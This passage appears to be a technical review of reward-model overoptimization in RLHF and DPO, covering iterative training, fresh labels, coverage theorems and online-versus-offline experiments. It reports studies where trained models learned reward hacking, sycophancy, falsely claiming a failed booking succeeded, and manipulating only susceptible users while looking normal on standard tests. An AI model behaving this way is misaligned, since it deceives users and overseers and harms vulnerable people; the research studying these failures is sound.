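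A reward model can be inaccurate on unfamiliar responses without scoring them too high on average. Training makes the overestimates matter more, because an underrated response loses probability and soon disappears from the samples, while an overrated one comes back in the next batch. In PPO, the error also spreads to earlier parts of a response. The critic learns to predict a high reward for any opening that leads to the overrated text, so the update makes those openings more likely too. Dai and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which unfamiliar responses inflate the critic's estimates and the updated policy produces more of them.

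Their intervention supports this account. With standard methods, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as overoptimization began. With BSPO, a method that assigns such tokens a very low value, the number stayed low and the gold reward kept rising with all three proxy sizes they tried.

Exploits can also come from familiar text. The proxy also misjudged about a quarter of the supported pairs, and a sycophantic answer can consist entirely of ordinary phrases. When Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO against a reward model fitted to human preferences, the rate at which it gave in to users who disputed a correct answer rose from 34% to 68%. With a KL penalty, it still rose to 54%. The policy didn't have to discover anything unusual, because the starting model already gave in often.

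## Iterative training and the effect of fresh labels

A frozen reward model scores an exploit the same way every time the policy produces it. Training in rounds lets developers collect new judgments on the policy's latest responses before training continues, which may change how the exploit is scored. Many pipelines instead use the same judge in every round, so an exploit that the judge scores highly can build up from one round to the next.

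### What happens in a round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple form of iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to every prompt in a batch, and a labeler picks the better one. The policy is trained on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

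*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies a version of iterative RLHF in which developers fit a new reward model to the labelled pairs in each round and then optimize a policy against it with PPO. PPO updates the policy thousands of times before the next labels arrive, so an exploit can dominate the policy's outputs before any labeler sees it.

Iterative training also gives developers choices that don't come up in a single run. They can fit the reward model to all the comparisons so far or only to the newest ones, continue from the last policy or restart from the supervised fine-tuned model, and measure drift from the original reference policy or from the previous round's policy.

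When each round measures drift from the previous round's policy, the effect of the reward compounds, as in the earlier formatting experiment. Kim and colleagues show that, for this reason, a policy trained with REBEL, an algorithm that fits the policy's log ratios to reward differences, would eventually put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REBEL, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 40.8% in the first round to 43.8% in the third, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a modified version that subtracts the reward the policy has already absorbed, the win rate was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The fifth-round difference is only about a point, so this is weak support for the theory.

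### A rare exploit over five rounds

In the three-response example, the exploit starts with a probability of one in a million. Suppose the policy generates 20,000 responses in each round. If the exploit's probability stays the same, five rounds give the same chance of sampling it as the 100,000 samples considered earlier. But training on other responses may make the exploit more likely. The table compares a constant probability with one that rises tenfold each round.

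| Round | Chance of having sampled the exploit, no change | Exploit's probability with tenfold growth | Expected copies in the round | Chance of having sampled it, tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in a million | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 10 in a million | 0.2 | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 100 in a million | 2 | 89% |
| 4 | 8% | 1,000 in a million | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 10,000 in a million | 200 | Nearly 100% |

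Modest changes in behavior can make an exploit ten times as likely. If the exploit takes six choices that each start with a 10% probability, raising each probability to 14.7% is enough. Labels that favor related responses could raise these probabilities before anyone has seen the complete exploit.

The effect of fresh labels on an exploit depends on the labeler. As with the exploration bonus, a judge that follows the flawed proxy usually prefers the exploit and makes it more common, while raters who follow the true reward usually reject it.

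Even those raters have a 27% chance of choosing the exploit the first time it appears. That mistake is permanent in a fixed dataset, but in iterative training it leads the policy to produce the exploit more often, and raters then reject it in most of the new comparisons. Fresh labels are less reliable at correcting the opposite mistake, because a good response that loses by chance becomes rarer and may never appear in another comparison.

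### Fresh labels from a gold model

Wolf and colleagues tested the fresh-label version over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided labels in place of humans, as in the OpenAI experiments of 2022. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the researchers added gold labels on responses to 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

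In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed.

Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far worked best, partly because this gave it four times as much data by the last round. But reward models fitted only to the newest comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, even though they had no more data. Labels on the policy's recent outputs therefore limit overoptimization better than the same number of labels on the starting model's outputs.

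The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in the fourth. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged again in every round as the policy moved beyond the kind of responses the reward model had trained on. Even when new labels show the last policy's errors, the next policy can make different ones.

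Restarting from the fine-tuned model worked much better than continuing from the previous policy. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of combining data, the restarted policies improved every round. Starting from a blend of earlier policies helped on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most didn't recover.

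They argue that the policy fails to recover because its outputs have lost variety. If a policy writes an exploit 99.9% of the time, all eight responses in a group will contain it 99.2% of the time. In those groups, even a perfect reward model has no better response to reinforce. Restarting brings the alternatives back but discards any real progress the policy has made.

These models are tiny by current standards. The gold model also labels consistently, and its labels aren't affected by fatigue or flattery, so the experiment shows what fresh labels can do when the labeler is reliable.

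### Errors that survive relabelling

Retraining can fail even with accurate ratings. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace one cause to the policy's objective. An overrated response has a delayed cost, because raters will mark it down and the next reward model will score it and similar responses lower. Optimizing the policy with that retraining in view would mean maximizing

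current reward + the response's effect, through retraining, on the policy's future reward.

The second term discourages responses that the reward model currently overrates. Standard iterative RLHF leaves it out, so the policy exploits the current reward model's errors in every round. In experiments with small neural networks, Gauthier and colleagues found that training without the term was especially likely to collapse when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Such a model can't be accurate everywhere, and fitting it to the latest outputs may make it less accurate elsewhere. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented the collapse, including in a test with Llama-3.2-1B. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit, but large networks generally don't have one.

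Raters can also reward a bias without liking it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied a model whose better answers tended to carry a bias. Raters preferred those answers for their quality, but training on their labels also amplified the bias. Iterative RLHF didn't fully solve the problem without sacrificing answer quality.

Since new human labels are expensive, some developers collect them only when the judge seems to be failing. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about physical tasks, tracks the policy on a separate evaluation based on human annotations. When the judge's reward rises without a matching improvement on that evaluation, the developers refine the judge on both good and bad outputs from the newest policy, so that it learns the boundary between them.

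Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) correct the reward during training instead. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its scores on outside benchmarks for counseling and creative writing eventually fell. Adding the penalties improved those scores and let training run longer. The method still had an advantage after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits the method had found.

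### Loops that keep the same judge

Kim and colleagues prove that iterative DPO converges quickly with exact labels, but note that with an inexact labeler it converges on the labeler's preferences. A preference for longer answers is a familiar example. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes work in which iterative DPO against a trained reward model improved answers but made them wordier, until the researchers added a length penalty.

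Patching one exploit may only lead the policy to another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge and found very long replies, needless questions, repetition of earlier turns and, in some replies, several options listed in parentheses. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length introduced new ones. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

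A model can also serve as its own judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) credits Self-Rewarding Language Models with the first widely noted loop in which one model writes the responses and judges them, so both abilities can improve together. But weaknesses shared by the two roles can also grow. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a long self-evaluation run in which reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator approved. Supplying the evaluator with correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

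The number of training problems may matter too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies a simplified model of self-rewarded training in which an update on one problem also affects the others. Above a threshold number of problems, the answers to all of them converge to the same one, so the self-assessed reward reaches its maximum and accuracy falls to chance. Doubling the strength of the link between problems cuts the threshold by a factor of about 4.6. Near the threshold, chance differences in sampling determine whether a run collapses in this way.

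But self-training doesn't always amplify a flaw. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) follows traits planted in a model as it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. The traits usually stayed level or faded. When one did grow under supervised fine-tuning, changing the random seed generally stopped it. Growth was more of a concern under DPO. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, a trait could grow while the text remained fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. Restarting each cycle from the initial model removed the growth, consistent with the result from iterated RLHF.

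The outcome also depends on what the self-judgment measures. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for such loops, using the model's own log probability for the response as the reward. In the three-response example, with β at 1 and drift measured from the latest policy, one ideal round squares each probability and rescales the results. The exploit falls from one in a million to about one in a trillion, but the better response also falls, from 10% to 1.2%. This loop shifts probability toward responses that are already likely, so it suppresses rare good answers as well as rare exploits.

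A decline over many rounds doesn't prove an exploit, either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes training on programming tasks in which performance rose and then collapsed, even though an automatic test verified the answers. The survey attributes this to the optimization itself, which can become unstable.

### New ratings from users who can be manipulated

New labels in every round can still reward the wrong behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users and repeated rounds of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paired comparisons.

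Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, the latest policy held one conversation from each of 160 starting situations per environment. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations (ten per environment) became positive examples, and the bottom sixteenth became negative ones. The policy then trained on these examples for one epoch with β = 0.1 before the next round.

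Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. In a booking task where the tool always failed and users couldn't see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The selection step helps explain the speed. A type of reply with a 1% probability has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160 conversations. If that one conversation gets a top rating, it makes up a tenth of the positive examples, ten times the reply type's share of the policy's output. A one-in-a-million reply would almost never appear in so few samples, so the more extreme behavior probably developed from milder versions that users also rated highly.

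When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to target those users and behave normally with the rest. It could identify them by character traits such as gullibility, or by an arbitrary cue. In one test, the users who could be manipulated liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behavior even faster. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

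This targeting makes the exploit hard to catch by sampling ordinary users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the starting model disappeared. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the filter changed which exploit earned the reward, so the model stopped lying and began steering users away from booking at all.

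No real users took part, and parts of the setup are deliberately unrealistic. In one environment, users who follow harmful advice then have a good experience. The results show that a few rounds of feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a deployed product.

### Whether a cautious offline start helps

Many developers run offline DPO before any online training. A strong penalty for drift in the offline stage should in principle leave fewer exploits for the online stage to find. Suppose the offline data in the three-response example contain the same error as the proxy. The ideal policy then gives the exploit a probability of about 450 in a million at β = 0.31, but only about 2 in a million at β = 2.379.

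Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite pattern at these values of β. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β = 0.31, 1 and 2.379, then trained each version online on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. To measure exploitation, they divided the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive gaps over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so exploitation was greatest after the most cautious DPO training, at β = 2.379.

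The evidence for this paradox is weak. With only three values of β, the totals would be in increasing order one time in six by chance, so the perfect rank correlation means little. The gap was also negative for most of the run, and the measure ignores negative values. A negative gap means that the proxy reward had risen less than the true accuracy, relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of what we would expect from reward hacking. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy was at or near zero. That would make the ratio meaningless.

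The mechanism that Sahoo and colleagues propose also has problems. They argue that a high β reduces the policy's entropy, so its responses vary less and it has fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward. But the three policies began online training with nearly identical entropies, between about 0.81 and 0.82, and in the proof meant to support the argument, entropy rises with β. Neither relationship holds in general when the reference policy favors some responses over others. In the three-response example, the entropy is 0.15 nats at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 0.2 and 0.33 before any training.

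The online stage also differed between the runs, because the strength of its KL penalty depended on β too. A stronger penalty would normally reduce exploitation, so this doesn't explain the higher total, but the experiment still didn't isolate the effect of the starting policy. A cleaner test would use the same online penalty for every starting policy and repeat each run with several random seeds.

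## What coverage theorems guarantee, and what they leave open

Most of the theory comparing offline and online training rests on coverage, which measures how likely the source of the training data is to write the responses another policy would write. If the source writes them often, a reward that is accurate on the data is also accurate on that policy's responses. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs broader coverage than online RLHF, and they infer that this explains why online methods are less prone to reward hacking. The inference is reasonable for exploits that become more probable through drift, but it doesn't extend to exploits that a reward model overrates, because the theorems limit only the reward model's average error, and a rare exploit hardly changes that average.

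### Three definitions of coverage

Each definition of coverage bounds the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which is how many times as often a policy produces response y as the reference policy does. The definitions differ in which policies the bound applies to.

Global coverage includes every possible policy:

π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_global, for all y and all π.

Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, C_global is one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response.

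KL-ball coverage includes only the policies within K nats of the reference:

π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_K, for all y and all π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K.

Single-policy coverage includes only the policy that training ought to find, which is the closed-form optimum for the true reward. Call it π_true:

π_true(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_single, for all y.

Song and colleagues use global and KL-ball coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares global with single-policy coverage.

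In the three-response example, where the reference probabilities are about 0.9, 0.1 and one in a million, the definitions give very different numbers:

| Coverage | Smallest valid ceiling | Response that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 1,000,000 | The exploit |
| KL ball of 1 nat | About 95,000 | The exploit |
| KL ball of 0.1 nats | About 12,000 | The exploit |
| Single-policy, at β = 0.1 | 9.4 | The better response |

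Single-policy coverage measures only whether the data contain the good responses. It is good here because the true optimum almost never produces the exploit. A limit on KL drift does little to restrict a rare response. A policy that moves only 0.1 nats can still make the exploit 12,000 times as likely, raising it to 1.2% of the output.

### How DPO can fail without global coverage

Song and colleagues judge a policy by the RLHF objective, computed with the true reward. They assume DPO fits the data well, meaning its implicit reward (adjusted by a constant for each prompt) has a small mean squared error on samples from the reference policy. They show in Proposition 4.1 that if global coverage fails, some policy meets this condition and still has an objective of minus infinity.

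The proof needs only three responses. Suppose the reference policy gives two of them a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. Let the true rewards of the first two be 0 and let β be 1, so the best policy is the reference itself. Now suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on both, a mean squared error of only 0.01. The policy then gives each of them

0.5 · exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.452.

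The two covered responses together have about 90.5% of the probability, and the other 9.5% goes to the response that the reference never produces. That share is 1 − exp(−error/β), so the same error at β = 0.1 would raise it to 63%. DPO's loss does not reflect this, because the margin between the two covered responses is exactly right.

The minus infinity is less alarming than it looks because it comes entirely from the KL penalty, which is infinite for any policy that can produce a response the reference can't, even if that response is excellent, as the third one could be. The proposition also shows only that a bad policy is compatible with a small error, not that training will find it. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even when IPO reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

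Strictly, global coverage fails only when the reference gives some response a probability of exactly zero. The softmax of a language model never does that, although sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens do. For an ordinary model, the relevant result is therefore Theorem 4.1, which guarantees that DPO falls short of the best objective by at most a constant times

C_global · √(mean squared error of the implicit reward).

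If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, this guarantee is informative only when the error is tiny. For real responses of several hundred tokens, C_global is so large that no achievable error is small enough to make the guarantee informative.

### The guarantee for online RLHF

For online training, Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward always lies between −R' and R', and that the policy reaches the exact optimum for that reward. Lemma 4.1 then limits how far the policy can drift:

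KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R'/β.

This follows from the closed-form solution. The optimum's KL divergence from the reference policy equals the optimum's average reward divided by β, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference policy's average reward divided by β. The KL divergence is therefore at most the difference between the two average rewards, divided by β. Both averages lie between −R' and R', so they differ by at most 2R', and the KL divergence is at most 2R'/β.

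Theorem 4.2 uses this limit to replace global coverage with KL-ball coverage. The shortfall is at most a constant times

C_K · √(mean squared error of the reward model), with K = 2R'/β.

Both theorems have nearly the same proof. The shortfall is at most the average error in the reward gap between two responses, one drawn from the best policy and the other from the trained policy. That average is at most the root mean square of the same error, which is at most the coverage constant times its value when both responses are drawn from the reference policy.

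The advantage for online training depends on assuming that rewards are bounded for RLHF but not for DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the DPO counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the reward model could give the third response an infinite score. They rule this out because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. This fairly describes practice, but it means the advantage comes from bounded rewards and a KL penalty on the policy's own samples. Fresh samples don't improve the reward model's accuracy in either theorem. Song and colleagues apply the same reasoning in HyPO, their proposed method, which adds an online KL penalty to DPO.

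### A one-in-a-million exploit

To test the inference about reward hacking, take the exploit from the three-response example. Its proxy reward is 2 and its true reward is −1, so the reward model is wrong by 3. Its contribution to the mean squared error under the reference policy is

0.000001 × 3² = 0.000009.

The reward model is exactly right about the other two responses, so by the standard of Theorem 4.2 it is excellent. How much KL does it take to exploit its one mistake? If p is the exploit's reference probability, the least KL that gives it a share q of the output is

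q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If exploits make up half of the outputs, this comes to about 6.2 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.62, while the exploits contribute at least 1 to the average proxy reward.

Lemma 4.1 doesn't rule this out. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so the proxy rewards can run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, which makes R' equal to 1. At β = 0.1 the lemma then allows 20 nats. Even a policy that writes nothing but the exploit is only 13.8 nats from the reference, so the KL ball contains every possible policy and C_K is the same as C_global. Theorem 4.2 bounds the shortfall by about

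1,000,000 × √0.000009 = 3,000,

before constant factors. The actual shortfall of the proxy's optimum is about 2.6. The bound is finite and correct, and it says nothing useful. To bring it below 1, the reward model would have to be right about the exploit to within 0.001.

A KL limit strict enough to help would also rule out good policies. In this example, the true optimum is about 2 nats from the reference, and another policy at the same distance could produce the exploit 17% of the time.

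A larger response space doesn't make the comparison between the methods more informative either. Raising a response from probability p to a share q uses roughly q · log(1/p) nats, so a limit of K nats allows the rarest response a share of about K/log(1/p). If that response has a probability of exp(−1000), 20 nats allow it about 2%. C_K is then about a fiftieth of C_global, but both are astronomically large. Song and colleagues note that C_K can grow exponentially, but assume that it is reasonably small.

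The proof that DPO can end up arbitrarily far from the reference uses a rare, overrated response. The response has a probability of 1/n⁴ and an implicit reward that is too high by n. As n grows, the mean squared error of 1/n² vanishes, while the distance from the reference increases without limit. A reward model can make the same mistake, up to its bound R'.

The inference therefore covers only part of the problem. Song and colleagues limit it to failures caused by data with insufficient coverage, and an online KL penalty does restrain drift toward responses that the reference never produces. But a smaller upper bound for online training doesn't mean that online training does better, particularly when both bounds are far above the worst possible result. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't account for the protection that a finite run can offer. Most runs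 of 100,000 samples would never encounter this exploit.

### When the errors have no ceiling

If rewards have no upper limit, a KL penalty may not limit the proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this can happen when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the starting model.

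For example, suppose that for every k there is a response with probability exp(−k) and a proxy reward of k². At k = 100 the reward is 10,000. A policy that writes this response 0.1% of the time, and keeps the other 99.9% of its output the same, gains 10 in average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.09 nats. With larger k, the policy can gain more reward with less KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors, where loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward might not be. Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail but not the one-in-a-million exploit, whose reward is only 2. The light-tailed result concerns the limit of a weak penalty and assumes that true usefulness also has no upper bound, so it doesn't apply to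 three responses with fixed rewards.

### Where the labels come from

A reward model's loss of accuracy on an optimized policy's samples is a case of distribution shift, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey from 2026, points out. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask where developers should collect true labels to correct a judge before training starts. Their Theorem 1, rewritten with β as the strength of the KL penalty, bounds the shortfall by

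(1/(2β)) · coverage · variance of the corrected judge's error.

Coverage here is the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the probability that the labelled sample includes it, taken over the policies on a path from the trained policy to the true optimum. This bound is much tighter than the one from Theorem 4.2. In the one-in-a-million example, with labels drawn from the reference policy, it is about 44 instead of 3,000. That is still far above the actual 2.6, but the formula shows that it would help to label responses an optimized policy might write.

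They prove how much this matters in a stylized problem with one good response and several bad ones that the judge overrates. The base model produces the bad ones with a small total probability p, and each label corrects the judge only on the response it was given to. Labelling the base model's own samples then takes about 1/p times as many labels as the best possible scheme. If bad responses make up 3% of the output, it takes roughly 33 times as many.

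An experiment on sycophancy came close to this prediction. After a user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, a language model had to choose between that answer and the correct one. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and its ideal policy at β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base model's answers left the error above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues then drew the answers to label from what they call the envelope, which favors any response that some plausible optimized policy would write often. With 256 of these labels, the error fell to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

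The researchers calculated these policies exactly instead of training them, so the experiment isolates the choice of labels but leaves out the effects of actual training. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes, using DPO and a judge corrected with eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they were envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model stood in for the physician in this test.

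### How quickly on-policy training converges

Coverage also changes during training, as each new policy generates the next batch of data. Kim and colleagues use this to contrast the number of comparisons that offline and on-policy DPO need. They assume that a policy's log odds are linear in a fixed set of features and measure error as the distance ε between the learned parameters and the target policy's. Their coverage constant C compares how much the features vary under the two policies, so it can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio.

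Any method that learns only from the starting policy's samples needs, in the worst case, on the order of

C / ε²

comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about

C · log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger,

where R limits how far the parameters can be from their starting values. The first batch has to contain roughly C comparisons before anything useful happens. After that, the policy is closer to the target, so it writes more informative responses and the next batch reduces the error further. Each round shrinks the error by a constant factor until sampling noise takes over, which is why the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

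Here are the formulas for R = 10 and C = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, a worst case that Kim and colleagues derive, leaving out constants and minor factors:

| Target error ε | Offline comparisons | On-policy comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential, which is true only of the factor that multiplies coverage. Once the target is precise enough, the total still grows with 1/ε², as in the second row, but coverage no longer multiplies that term.

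These guarantees require labels that follow the true preferences. With a flawed judge, on-policy DPO converges to the judge's preferences instead. It would probably reach the optimum for those preferences at the same kind of rate, provided that the policy class can represent it, but this is an inference from the proof and not one of the theorems.

The coverage constant would change, though, because it depends on the target. Measured by probability ratios, the reference covers the true optimum to within a factor of 9.4, but the proxy's optimum only to within a factor of about 970,000. An exploit that shares no features with ordinary responses could therefore stay out of reach for any batch of practical size. An exploit that relies on a shared feature, such as length, would be covered much better, and the fast rate could apply to it almost immediately.

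*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also proves that, under certain conditions on the possible preferences, the total regret of online RLHF without an exploration bonus never exceeds a fixed constant. Total regret is the shortfall summed over all rounds. This result seems to conflict with the earlier example in which online DPO misses the best response for a very long time. The likely explanation is that the constant is very large. The proof relies on no response's probability changing by more than a factor of exp(2B/β), where B bounds the rewards. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is 485 million.

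### Online training can lose coverage

Not every online algorithm improves coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO. It measures coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a response with the highest reward. Theorem 2.1 gives problems in which the starting policy needs at most six samples, but during training the number rises to a level exponential in the required precision. The average reward keeps rising as this happens. Training then stalls because the best response has become too rare to contribute much to the gradient.

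This happens because REINFORCE pushes each response in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, a nearly equal one has a reward of 0.98 and a probability of 60%, and a worthless one has the remaining 23%. The nearly equal response gets a push more than three times as strong, so the first small update slightly lowers the best response's probability even though its advantage is the largest. The theorem uses exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, since a penalty weak enough to permit the optimum also permits this drop in the best response's probability.

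In theory, resetting the reference to the latest policy at intervals solves the problem. Each stage can use a strong penalty to keep the best response from disappearing, while the resets let the policy move as far from the original reference as it needs to. But "best" means best according to the training reward. This is why Kim and colleagues object to repeated resets, which compound the reward's effect. By inference, a method that keeps a rare good response from disappearing under an accurate reward will do the same for a rare exploit under a flawed one, and the collapse that makes REINFORCE inefficient may sometimes prevent the policy from reaching an exploit.

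### Offline guarantees with weaker coverage

Offline training can also manage with less than global coverage if the algorithm is cautious about responses it has rarely seen. Zhao, Ji and colleagues use pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward before optimizing. When every response is independent, the penalty is proportional to

1 / √(number of observations · π_ref(y)).

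With 100,000 observations in the three-response example, this penalty is 0.003 for the ordinary response, 0.01 for the better one and 3.2 for the exploit. Subtracting the penalties leaves the better response with a score of 0.49 and the exploit with −1.2. The constants in the actual algorithm make the penalties larger but keep the order the same.

With pessimism, single-policy coverage is enough to get within ε of the best KL-regularized objective using about 1/ε observations. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the number of observations must grow in proportion to coverage, so this rate is close to the best possible. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise treats single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for this kind of offline learning. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches the 1/ε rate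 without pessimism, under its own condition on how well the data cover a pair of policies.

Ordinary RLHF probably can't rely on single-policy coverage. Song and colleagues conjecture this because a KL penalty isn't a strong enough form of pessimism, and the three-response example supports their conjecture. Multiplying the single-policy constant of 9.4 by the root mean square error of 0.003 gives a predicted shortfall of about 0.03, but the actual shortfall is about 90 times larger. Song and colleagues also note that the pessimistic algorithm designed for preference data requires too much computation for language models. Penalties based on the chi-squared divergence are a more practical way to get a similar effect.

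Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a guarantee for DPO, IPO and related losses that requires coverage only of the optimal policy. This is consistent with the claim that DPO needs global coverage, because the two results use different assumptions and measures of success. Agarwal and colleagues assume that every policy's log probabilities stay within fixed limits, which excludes the zero-probability responses that cause the infinite penalty in Proposition 4.1. They also measure KL in the opposite direction, averaged over the optimal policy's samples.

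KL divergence in that direction penalizes exploits only lightly. In the counterexample with two covered responses, the policy that produces the third response 9.5% of the time has an infinite KL divergence from the optimum in the usual direction, but only 0.1 nats in the direction that Agarwal and colleagues use. Their guarantee ensures that the trained policy still produces the good responses reasonably often, but even when the divergence is small, a noticeable share of its responses can be bad.

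### What the theorems count as true

In the positive results, the true reward is whatever produced the labels. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, their preference for length belongs to the true reward, and padding isn't an exploit as far as the mathematics is concerned. The guarantees therefore can't detect exploits inherited from consistently biased labels. For the other routes, the gaps depend on the method:

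| Training | Assumptions | Guarantee | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO (Song and colleagues) | Global coverage; implicit reward accurate on average | Shortfall of order C_global times the root mean square error | Drift to rare responses, since C_global is enormous for language models |
| Offline with pessimism (Zhao and colleagues) | Single-policy coverage; unbiased observations of the true reward | Within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε observations | Exploits that the labels themselves reward |
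| Iterative on-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | True preference labels in every round; linear features; large enough batches | Fast convergence to the true optimum | Fast convergence to an exploit if a flawed judge supplies the labels |
| Online RLHF (Song and colleagues) | KL-ball coverage; bounded reward model, accurate on average; ideal optimization | KL of at most 2R'/β; shortfall of order C_K times the root mean square error | A rare response with a bounded but badly inflated reward |

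## Experiments that compare online and offline training on the same preferences

The coverage theorems don't settle whether online or offline training does better in practice. The most direct experiments use the same starting model, preferences and loss for both, and change only where the training responses come from. Online training usually does better. But these experiments measure overall answer quality, so they reveal little about which exploits each method reaches.

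### Changing only the samples

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to relabel four datasets: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the gold labels. In the online runs, they first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those labels, then used it to label pairs of new responses that the policy generated during training. The online runs therefore had no more information about the gold model's preferences than the offline runs did.

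Online and offline training both used the IPO loss, with a target margin of 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. The setup favored offline training, because the researchers pooled offline results from several learning rates, values of β and run lengths but used a single setting for the online runs. To measure true quality, they had the gold model compare each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model.

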